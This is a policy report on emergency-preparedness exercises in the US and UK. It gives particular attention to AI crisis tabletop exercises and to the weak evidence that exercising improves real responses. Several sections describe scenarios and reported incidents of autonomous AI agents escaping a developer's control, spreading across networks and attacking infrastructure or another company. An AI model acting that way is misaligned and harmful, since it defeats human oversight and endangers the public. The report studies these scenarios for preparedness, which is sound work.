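| Who judges | The company first, then the NRC; FEMA for the governments | The NRC | The company, with the NRC observing |
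| What becomes of findings | The company must correct them; the NRC can order a repeat | The company must correct them; the NRC checks | Probably the same |

The public sees far more of the nuclear plants' emergency exercises than of GridEx or the National Level Exercises. FEMA holds a public meeting on each exercise, the NRC publishes its inspection reports, and anyone can look up a particular plant's performance indicator. Companies still admit mistakes despite this publicity, perhaps because inspectors are more likely to penalise a fault that a company's own critique missed than one it found.

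Force-on-force results are mostly secret because they describe how to attack a nuclear plant, but the NRC reports on them to Congress every year. NRC staff noted that the report's format will have to change because there will no longer be formal outcomes to include.

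## The United Kingdom's national exercising program

The British government covers every kind of national emergency with a single National Exercising Programme. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, directs the program. The program has no regulator, whereas a federal regulator checks the single-hazard exercises at American nuclear plants. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) advises public bodies on running their own exercises but has no legal force.

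The government calls its largest exercises Tier 1. According to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, these are national exercises that involve ministers and the activation of COBR, the Cabinet Office briefing rooms from which the government manages a crisis. An exercise without ministers does not count as Tier 1, whereas American officials spent years trying to get cabinet secretaries to take part in the TOPOFF exercises.

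### Departments, risks and local forums

For each serious risk, one "lead government department" must identify the danger and make sure that plans exist for response and recovery. The health department leads on pandemics, for example. Officials therefore know before an outbreak which department is in charge, something the players in Denver never settled. The model works less well when an emergency hits many services at once. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, states that the office has strengthened its leading role in such emergencies since the pandemic. In 2025 the office also merged the team that prepares for emergencies with the team that manages them.

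Planners can take scenarios from the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list of the most serious dangers to the country. The public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 87 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

The lead department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Expert panels review it. Officials then score the impact from 1 to 5 and estimate the likelihood. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, and its scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

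Like the fifteen American planning scenarios, the register gives every planner the same starting point. But the government keeps revising it, and it includes accidents. The 2026 edition has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which Defence Online (2026) links to the CrowdStrike outage that disabled computers around the world in July 2024.

Local bodies handle most of the response to an emergency. Emergency services, councils and other responders plan together for their area through local resilience forums, 38 in England and four in Wales. The forums take part in national exercises alongside the ministries.

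### What the Covid-19 Inquiry asked for

The program did not guarantee that exercises would take place. NHS England described the 2025 pandemic exercise as the first of its kind in nearly a decade. The previous one, an influenza exercise called Cygnus, took place in 2016, and COVID-19 reached Britain between the two. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until 2020, during the pandemic.

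The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report in July 2024. It found that governments had failed to learn from past exercises and that the pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was outdated and untested, according to a summary by the law firm Harper Macleod. The country had prepared for influenza, and officials had also based the worst-case scenario in the national risk assessment on influenza. Planners who followed that assessment would therefore not have rehearsed for a coronavirus.

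Two of the recommendations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* concern exercises. The first is that the UK government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland should hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. The exercise should cover every stage, from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years, and consider how to help vulnerable people.

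The second recommendation covers all civil emergency exercises. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024), each government should publish a report on the findings within three months of completing an exercise, and a plan of specific steps within six months, except for reasons of national security. These terms are stricter than FEMA's six-month limit for reports, but governments don't have to follow an inquiry's recommendations.

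The government responded in January 2025 by announcing the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. According to Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned*, it promised to communicate the findings as the Inquiry had recommended and to train more than 4,000 people a year for emergency roles.

### Exercise Mighty Oak

In 2023, a year before the Inquiry reported, the government tested its plans for restoring electricity after a total failure of the national grid, in an exercise called Mighty Oak. The risk register rates such a failure as unlikely but catastrophic. Anyone without a generator would lose power at once, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would soon fail too.

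The public knows little about how the exercise went. Lord Hunt, an energy minister, told the House of Lords in May 2025 that it had been "very successful" and had produced "a number of learning points", but his answer did not list them (Parallel Parliament, *Energy Grid Resilience*, 2025). He added that the government had a strong framework for overseeing the recommendations. Ministers were still carrying out the recommendations in April 2025, when a blackout across Spain and Portugal led members of parliament to ask about them.

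Some of the remedies may reasonably take two years if they involve new equipment or contracts. But an outsider cannot tell a recommendation that takes two years from one that nobody has started. An action plan of the kind the Inquiry described would show the difference. The government could withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish how many recommendations there were and how many it had completed.

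### Exercise Pegasus

Pegasus, which the government had announced in its response to the Inquiry, simulated a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) reproduces the health department's account of the design. Players worked through the emergence phase on 18 September, containment on 9 October, and mitigation on 30 October. In the mitigation phase, officials try to limit the harm from a disease they can no longer contain.

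The three weeks between sessions presumably let the scenario jump ahead without taking thousands of people away from their jobs for months. An AI exercise could use the same design, since the Medicare breach took 97 days to become public and no exercise can run that long. But players come to each session rested, so nobody learns how a team performs in its sixth week of a crisis.

The health department led Exercise Pegasus with the UK Health Security Agency. Every government department, the devolved governments, public agencies and local resilience forums were due to take part, and the organisers also involved businesses, charities and academics. According to its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), the Scottish Government planned to use the exercise to test a new pandemic plan for social care. Officials also tried out a tool that estimates how many people an emergency would hit especially hard,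 which addresses the Inquiry's point about vulnerable groups. The Cabinet Office's account of Pegasus does not include the exercise's cost.

Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). A fourth phase, on recovery, was to follow in the summer of 2026, and the government intends to publish one report covering all four phases. In July 2026 it still aimed to publish the report in "winter 2026".

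Whether that meets the Inquiry's deadlines depends on when the exercise ended.

| Counting from | Report due | Action plan due | Government's target for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of live play, 5 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 May 2026 | Winter 2026 |
| End of the recovery phase, at the latest 31 August 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 28 February 2027 | Winter 2026 |

On the first reading, the government has missed the deadline, and a report published in December would be about ten months late. The second reading gives the government more time, because the Inquiry counted from the completion of an exercise and recovery is part of a pandemic. Even then, a December report would be slightly late and a February one nearly three months late.

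The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 strategy on 25 March 2026, less than five months after live play ended. It draws on early findings from Pegasus and sets out how the government will improve its preparations up to 2030, so ministers could argue that it does part of the job of an action plan. But it combines lessons from Pegasus with lessons from COVID-19 and the Inquiry, and a government strategy cannot replace an account of how the government performed.

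Waiting for all four phases also meant that the full report was not available during a real outbreak. In May 2026 hantavirus broke out on a ship, the *MV Hondius*, and officials had to evacuate more than 20 British nationals. Ministries had the interim findings by then, but a local forum that wanted the full report would have had to wait at least another six months. The organisers of GridEx published their report in under four months, although they did not need four governments to agree on it. The government could have published a short report on the first three phases and added the recovery phase later.

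### Who judges, and what outsiders can read

The health department led Pegasus and is also responsible for the report on it, a weakness the exercise shares with the TOPOFF exercises and GridEx. The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 committed the government to independent panels that will examine its preparations for the gravest national risks, and the Cabinet Office held a pilot that December. The panels will review plans and preparedness in general. The Cabinet Office could strengthen both the panels and the exercises by sending panel members to watch the next Tier 1 exercise, where they would see whether people follow the plans.

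The government has also begun to challenge its own assessments. In 2026 it assigned a team to look for weaknesses in its review of 23 national response capabilities, but the review is internal. Similar reviews of local forums have covered cyberattacks, telecommunications failures and disrupted water supplies. Responders can share lessons from exercises and real emergencies on an online platform, and the government regularly publishes a digest. The digest can help planners in other counties, but it does not show whether the department that made a mistake has corrected it.

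The public will probably learn even less from the next large exercise, Operation Albiston Shadow, because the Inquiry's exception for national security could plausibly cover most of its findings. In 2027, the exercise will test the response to "hybrid" attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and cyberattacks. Defence Online describes it as the largest home defence exercise in decades, lasting several days and involving ministers and hundreds of officials. The government is also revising its "War Books", the classified plans for responding to conflict, which it last updated in 2004.

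### AI as a "chronic" risk

On 3 February 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on how the government can manage the risk of losing control of AI. Seventeen days later, ministers received two parliamentary questions on the subject.

Asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would. He replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had a separate AI risk register that did include loss of control. The guide to the July edition still treats AI as a chronic risk and does not list loss of control among the new entries.

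Whether a risk is labelled acute or chronic affects exercise planning. The government defines acute risks as discrete, time-limited events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks wear down the economy, security or way of life over years, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method and do not place them on the register's grid of impact and likelihood. An exercise planner can therefore find a worst-case scenario for a water supply failure in the register, but would have to look elsewhere for one about AI loss of control.

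"Chronic" suits some effects of AI, such as the gradual loss of jobs or of trust in what people see online. But the government's definition of "acute" covers incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted three days and required people to stop it while it was happening.

Officials have reasons to hesitate before adding an entry, since experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all and the register deliberately excludes highly unlikely extremes. However, a risk can be unlikely and hard to estimate and still qualify. The register's lowest band is for events with less than a 0.2 percent chance, and its entries include a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Officials could also begin with an incident slightly worse than those of 2026, without deciding how likely a permanent loss of control is.

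The government prepares for consequences that many risks share, so Britain is better prepared than the missing entry suggests. But, as with THIRA, this preparation does not cover finding and stopping the agents.

AI can also enter an exercise through another risk, because departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. The guide's example is AI that helps attackers launch cyberattacks faster and more easily. Planners would have to go beyond that example to write a scenario in which an AI system attacks without a person directing it.

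### Who would run an AI exercise?

The other parliamentary question was how the government coordinates preparations across departments for a loss of control of AI. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, replied on 5 March that the AI Security Institute, a government research body, was studying whether models could evade human control and how prone they are to act against their developers' intentions. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which will distribute up to £27 million for research on making AI follow human goals. This research is a way to prevent an emergency, but it would not establish whom a minister should contact during one. Narayan did not mention an exercise.

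The Cabinet Office's progress report of July 2026 does not mention one either, although it covers both Pegasus and the home defence exercise. A department may have held a small or classified one. The same month, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI up to 2030, which Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes. They range from slower progress than people expect to very rapid progress. Officials can use them to check whether a policy would work in different futures, but they are not an exercise because nobody has to make decisions under time pressure.

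The British system suits AI better than THIRA in one respect. It assigns a risk to a department instead of a place, so it can cope with an incident that has no obvious location. DSIT is the natural lead department, since it already has the AI risk register. But DSIT now also coordinates planning for another rare and technical hazard, severe space weather such as solar storms that disrupt electronics, and its record there is not encouraging. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that exercises had done little to test the response plans, and that the centre of government did not fully understand how different industries intended to respond. The finding is a warning for AI planning, though DSIT inherited at least part of the problem.

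An AI emergency would also involve risks that other departments are responsible for. If the agents shut down hospital computers, the health department would have a claim to lead the response. A UK Parliament committee that examined the national security strategy found "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments are responsible for what, and doubted whether Cabinet Office oversight was strong enough.

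Writing the scenario should be easier than agreeing on who leads. The AI Security Institute already studies how a model might escape control, and few governments have comparable expertise. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the same engineering method that Carlucci and colleagues used, suggests that AI companies share with government the accident scenarios they develop, for use in tabletop exercises.

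Companies would have to agree to that and to take part. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main British law on emergencies, sets out the duties of local responders, a group that does not include frontier developers in California. In a 2025 report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Tommy Shaffer Shane called for emergency powers to make AI companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. He told TIME that without new powers, "the government is going to be scrambling to find levers". The report also recommends requiring companies to report serious incidents, according to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, by the law firm Burges Salmon.

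The review of the 2004 act, due to report in March 2027, is an opportunity to consider such duties, though the government describes its aim as "targeted changes". Narayan said ministers would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps. An exercise could supply some of that evidence before an emergency does. Officials could invite a developer, run the scenario to the point where someone has to switch off a model that hospitals rely on, and ask government lawyers which law allows a minister to order the shutdown.

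## AI crisis exercises held so far

Since 2024, government agencies, research groups and AI companies have held dozens of exercises on AI emergencies. Most lasted a few hours, and many dealt with people misusing AI rather than with AI escaping human control. In a 2025 RAND exercise, people playing members of the US cabinet had to respond to rogue AI agents and decide whether to order a shutdown. They did not know how to switch off the dangerous systems without switching off everything else.

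### CISA's exercises with AI companies

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. The law firm Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* gives the date as 13 June. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. CISA's list of participants does not name Anthropic or Google, but it ends with "other leading technology firms".

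The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described it as the compromise of a critical AI system, so the AI was apparently the target of the attack. CISA withheld the details at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described as standard practice. CISA has since posted scenarios from the series on its website.

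Clayton Romans, an official in the CISA partnership that hosted the exercise, told Axios that it helped the agency learn whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. Such contacts matter; OpenAI, for example, sent its Medicare warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public.

CISA then held a second exercise and added companies that use AI in critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants tested a draft playbook on how companies and governments should work together on AI security incidents. CISA had planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 and released it in January 2025. Few if any other AI exercises have tested a document that grew out of an earlier exercise.

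The playbook mainly covers information sharing. It might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face tell each other what they knew sooner in July 2026, but an on-call engineer deciding whether to halt a test run needs a different document.

### Emergency dispatchers and a possible loss of control

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, held a tabletop exercise on 30 January 2025 in the building where Fairfax County, Virginia, houses several of its public-safety agencies (*CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*, 2025). Local, state and federal officials first heard presentations on how AI was improving. They then discussed how tools already on the market could slow down emergency services, shut them down for long periods or make the public distrust them.

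The group published no specific findings. Its director concluded that the threat was outpacing preparedness, a view he may well have held before the exercise. Including dispatchers was more useful than this conclusion, because they would probably be among the first to notice if an AI incident cut off water or disabled hospital computers, and most AI exercises leave them out.

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington about a possible loss-of-control incident at a frontier AI company. Players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers including China. They first received ambiguous intelligence about the incident. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial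 general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can.

One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every contingency. The ambiguous intelligence in the exercise was realistic, since OpenAI staff misread an alert about escaping agents in June 2026. But the scenario also included a Chinese breakthrough, which is a crisis in itself and probably left players less time to ask what the company should do about its model. The institute said it would use the results in its research on loss of control. In February 2026 it published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which sets out a method for monitoring warning signs.

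### Rogue agents in Los Angeles

RAND has run far more AI crisis exercises than anyone else. In its "Day After" games, 10 to 16 players act as members of the Principals Committee and advise the President on a crisis over two turns. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The games last two hours and require no preparation from the players.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Their scenario is the closest to loss of control among the exercises held so far. It began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. In the first turn, unknown attackers had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that autonomous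 AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and taken control of factories, and they did not communicate.

The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted forces ready around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly do all of this at once, so players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening defences for power and water systems.

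Players found it harder than they expected to shut systems down. In all four games they wanted to disconnect machines that might be infected, but they doubted the government could do it on a large scale and did not know which machines were most at risk. Private companies owned many of these machines, and foreign manufacturers had made some. Players in two games also worried that building shutdown switches into so many products would create security and civil rights problems.

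In the second turn, players wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that a response would depend on. In two games, players disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

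RAND's figures add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The fourth game had only officials, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. The points raised in every game are more convincing because experienced officials and young researchers arrived at them separately.

RAND does not mention any players from AI companies. The players noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. In July 2026, OpenAI staff worked out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, using files that cabinet secretaries could not have seen.

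The scenario also begins late, when the agents are already running on other people's machines. A developer's staff would have had their best chance to stop the agents earlier, when they were still on the company's own computers, but no player gets to make that decision. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a fast way to identify the attacker, which could show whether that ability would change their decisions.

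### RAND's other games

RAND later ran a larger set of games about loss of control over AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games held from June 2025 to February 2026. Three of the five scenarios were about energy in Europe, energy on the Korean peninsula, and business and civil society. Players had to make decisions when technical control, economic stability, and public trust in institutions might collapse together.

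AI was mostly the subject of the dispute in another seven games, which RAND held between June 2025 and April 2026. Each lasted two hours. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again played members of the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China ran an online campaign to exploit Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and about its safety, and the campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

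According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. State and local officials might be the first to face a foreign influence campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommended clarifying who has authority over such campaigns and naming a clear lead when one crosses state lines. These findings and recommendations do not concern an AI system out of control, but many would apply to one.

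Another ten games, with 119 participants, dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario as misuse of AI. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" of simulations in total but gives no exact number.

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which players explore how AI might develop over time. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games held over four years, including how AI races destabilise relations between countries. Because the game focuses on development over time, it reveals little about what officials would do on the first night of an emergency.

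### Exercises with governments

RAND also used its method in Europe, holding one session each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, helped develop the exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials at each session played cabinet members in a country whose government had funded a frontier model, the fictional FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

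In the first turn, ministers could pressure the developer, but only by admitting that they had backed a dangerous product. In the second, a competitor released a model with the same abilities and few safeguards that anyone could download, which left the government with no company to pressure.

Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers, which a government could do without a new law.

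In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives took part in a war game that simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The attackers used AI, but a foreign government controlled it.

No government appears to have announced an exercise on AI loss of control in the second half of 2026, even after the Hugging Face intrusion. A government may have held one in secret or without attracting much attention.

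### What the companies rehearse in private

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that the executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The cause could be a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test or a person misusing a released model. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

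OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it did not consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* nor NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* offers independent evidence of the exercises, so public knowledge of them comes from one story based largely on unnamed sources.

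In that story the planning focuses mainly on politics. The executives expect the public to turn against AI and a Democratic Congress to try to shut it down quickly. They see no chance of new regulation now, but they want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster, so they are rushing to educate members of Congress. One proposal with support in both parties and parts of the industry is a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system, and RAND's players had similar doubts.

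An exercise that starts with the public's reaction leaves out the hours in which staff might still have prevented the damage. Companies do have good reasons to prepare for hearings in Congress, and Axios may have emphasised the politics because its readers care about it. OpenAI's exercises may well include engineers practising a shutdown, although its statement mentions only discussion.

### How much the findings agree

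The table lists the exercises about emergencies, leaving out Intelligence Rising and the companies' private ones.

| Organiser and subject | Date | Length | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA: attack on an AI system | 13 June 2024 | 4 hours | More than 50 experts from government and companies |
| CISA: test of the draft playbook | Later in 2024 | Not given | AI companies and infrastructure operators |
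| Center for AI Policy: emergency services | 30 January 2025 | Not given | Public-safety agencies, federal officials, AI experts |
| Institute for Security and Technology: possible loss of control | 8 April 2025 | Not given | Participants at a symposium |
| RAND: rogue agents in Los Angeles (4 games) | From spring 2025 | 2 hours each | 50 officials and analysts |
| RAND: five loss-of-control scenarios (26 games) | June 2025 to February 2026 | 2 hours each | Not given |
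| RAND: Chinese campaign against AI (7 games) | June 2025 to April 2026 | 2 hours each | Former officials, law students, academics, RAND staff |
| RAND: AI-designed virus (10 games) | Published April 2026 | 2 hours each | 119 officials, analysts and specialists |
| RAND: criminal misuse in Europe (3 sessions) | Published July 2026 | Not given | 15 to 20 senior officials at each |
| US lawmakers: crisis over Taiwan | July 2026 | Not given | Members of the House of Representatives |

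Several exercises exposed the same weaknesses. In both the Los Angeles games and the games about the Chinese campaign, players could not identify the attacker quickly and did not know who had the authority or the means to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's players had no plan setting this out. Officials in Europe had no agreed trigger for declaring a crisis, a gap that Somani and colleagues had already found by studying existing plans.

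These findings are less independent than they look because RAND ran 50 of the games in the table using much the same method. The method also influences the answers. The designers of the Los Angeles scenario withheld the attacker's identity, so players were bound to say that they needed it. RAND's researchers were looking for capabilities and plans that players wished they had, and players who have just spent two hours failing to control a simulated crisis will probably want more of both.

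The agreement still deserves weight because evidence from outside the games supports it. Officials in Denver and New Orleans did not know who was in charge, and OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The argument for a trigger is probably the strongest, since officials from three governments ran into the problem while trying to do something else.

### What nobody has tested

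All the exercises with published accounts were discussions. No engineer had to revoke a password, search rented computers for copies of a model, or switch off a service that hospitals were using. A player in the Los Angeles games could recommend isolating a data centre without finding out who could contact the company, whether it would agree, or how long it would take.

The exercises also do not appear to have brought AI developers and governments together to rehearse a loss of control. CISA brought AI companies and federal agencies together, but to practice responding to an attack on an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology and RAND worked on loss of control, but neither names an AI developer among the players in the exercises it describes in most detail. The companies may be rehearsing loss of control by themselves. A joint exercise would test whether a developer's staff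 and a government duty officer understand each other during an overnight emergency.

No organizer is known to have brought the same players back to see whether they had improved. RAND looks for new audiences because it wants a wide range of ideas about a problem nobody understands well. This makes sense for research, but putting fifty people through one simulated crisis each doesn't make a country better prepared.

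### Why the exercises are not a program

Participation in these exercises is voluntary. RAND invites players and sets a date once it is confident that at least ten will attend. The organisers decide what to exercise and when, and RAND funds most of its games from its own income and philanthropic gifts. RAND comes closest to running a standing program because it uses a common method, repeats its scenarios and publishes reports, but it cannot require agencies or companies to act on its reports. CISA, a government agency, followed its first exercise with a second, but its account of the series lists no others.

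The organisers also write the scenarios. RAND made small changes to the Los Angeles scenario between games, which sharpened the discussion but makes the four groups harder to compare. AI companies presumably write the scenarios for their own exercises.

No one judges the players' performance in RAND's games. Notetakers record what players discuss and want, and researchers look for patterns across the games. Players have no targets to meet, such as notifying the governor within an hour. This is reasonable for early exercises, because there is no plan to score players against.

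Most findings become recommendations with no responsible agency or deadline. RAND, for example, recommends that "the U.S. government" be able to analyse AI models quickly, but does not say which department should build this capability or by when. CISA's playbook is the main exception, since CISA both ran the exercises and was responsible for the document.

Research groups have published a good deal about their exercises. RAND released its report on the Los Angeles games in October 2025, within about half a year of the first game. The report describes the scenario, the players and their disagreements in more detail than FEMA has released about any recent National Level Exercise. Outsiders know almost nothing about the companies' exercises, although only the companies could switch off their own models.

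## Does repeated exercising improve real responses?

AI exercises are too new to show whether players improve with practice, and older exercise programs have produced little evidence on the question. Researchers agree that people learn something from exercises, but few have studied how participants later perform in real emergencies.

Large emergencies are too rare to evaluate with the usual statistics. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014) notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data for comparing different kinds of preparation.

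When a disaster does allow a comparison, places that held exercises differ in other ways from places that didn't. A hospital that volunteers for exercises probably also has a keen emergency planner and newer equipment, so if it copes well, it is hard to tell how much the exercises helped. The bias can also make exercises look less effective than they are, because cities that expect trouble tend to exercise more and may then face worse disasters.

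Most researchers therefore settle for asking participants what they think right after an exercise. After pandemic tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 percent of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. They may have been right, but people who have just spent a day working hard with colleagues tend to speak well of it.

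### What the reviews found

In 2017 Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises, 65 of them from the United States. Participants generally felt better prepared and clearer about their own and their partners' roles. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on a real response, so the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted or helped anyone.

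The evidence had not improved much eight years later. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, screened 439 studies for lessons on designing better exercises and kept 15. Ten of these each evaluated a single exercise, and in many the people who drew the lessons had also designed the exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues say that research on how exercises affect real emergencies is underdeveloped.

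Research on full-scale exercises has the same problem. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of simulation in full-scale exercises for response to disasters*, found that evaluators had measured such different things that nobody could combine the results into one estimate of effectiveness. Research on evaluation itself was also scattered, and Beerens and Tehler (2016) wrote *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* because no comprehensive overview existed. HSEEP's ratings would not have provided a common measure, because each host sets its own targets.

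A few studies go beyond opinions. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes one by Syahirul Alim and colleagues, who tested participants' knowledge before and after training, then scored their skills with a checklist during an exercise. They concluded that the program worked, but doing well in an exercise is only a reason to hope that participants would do well in a disaster. *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents* asks whether exercises contribute to preparedness or are "ritualism". It counted the items for improvement in evaluation reports on Dutch hospital crisis teams from two different times. The count is a shaky measure, because a shorter list could mean a better team or a less attentive evaluator.

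According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa said their joint exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. This evidence comes from a real emergency, but the countries were judging themselves. Participants rated the same exercises lowest at identifying key gaps, the benefit that organisations in the 2017 review reported most often.

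Most of the research is too weak to distinguish a large benefit from no benefit, so it doesn't suggest that exercises are useless. Individual disasters that followed well-documented exercises are therefore more important as evidence than they would otherwise be.

### Manchester's hospitals

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people and injured 237 as a crowd left a concert at Manchester Arena. The region's health services had held two exercises two months before. In Exercise Elsa, 108 people, mostly commanders, talked through an attack with about 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, simulated a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport in real time. It sent 187 imaginary patients to hospitals, which had to treat them with their available staff and operating theatres. Both exercises used a new draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

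In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 attacks in Britain. Of the 86 who answered, nearly all from Manchester, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

| Survey question | Exercised | Not exercised | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of own training (average score) | 3.61 | 3.06 | Yes |
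| Effectiveness of own response (average score) | 4.06 | 3.94 | No |
| Clear about own main role | 92% | 90% | No |
| Command and coordination in the organisation (average score) | 4.33 | 4.30 | No |
| Communication with other organisations (average score) | 3.42 | 3.64 | No |

The survey compared the groups on 18 such measures, and only the first row differed significantly. With 18 comparisons, one will often look significant by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference (p = 0.001). Exercised staff felt better trained but did not rate their own response higher. Skryabina and colleagues suggest that experienced staff helped the others, which would hide a benefit of the exercises because unexercised staff shared in it. One consultant recalled that colleagues who had skipped the exercises told him they were glad he was there.

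The interviews are more persuasive than the scores because staff described how the exercise changed what they did. One kept operating theatre space free for head injuries after learning in the exercise how much it mattered. Hospitals treated injured parents and children together. Blood transfusion staff had fixed several simple problems that Socrates exposed. Ambulance controllers did not have to ring each hospital to ask whether it could take ten patients, because the plan already set the number. The plan was unfinished, and staff might not have followed it if they had not just seen it work in the exercise.

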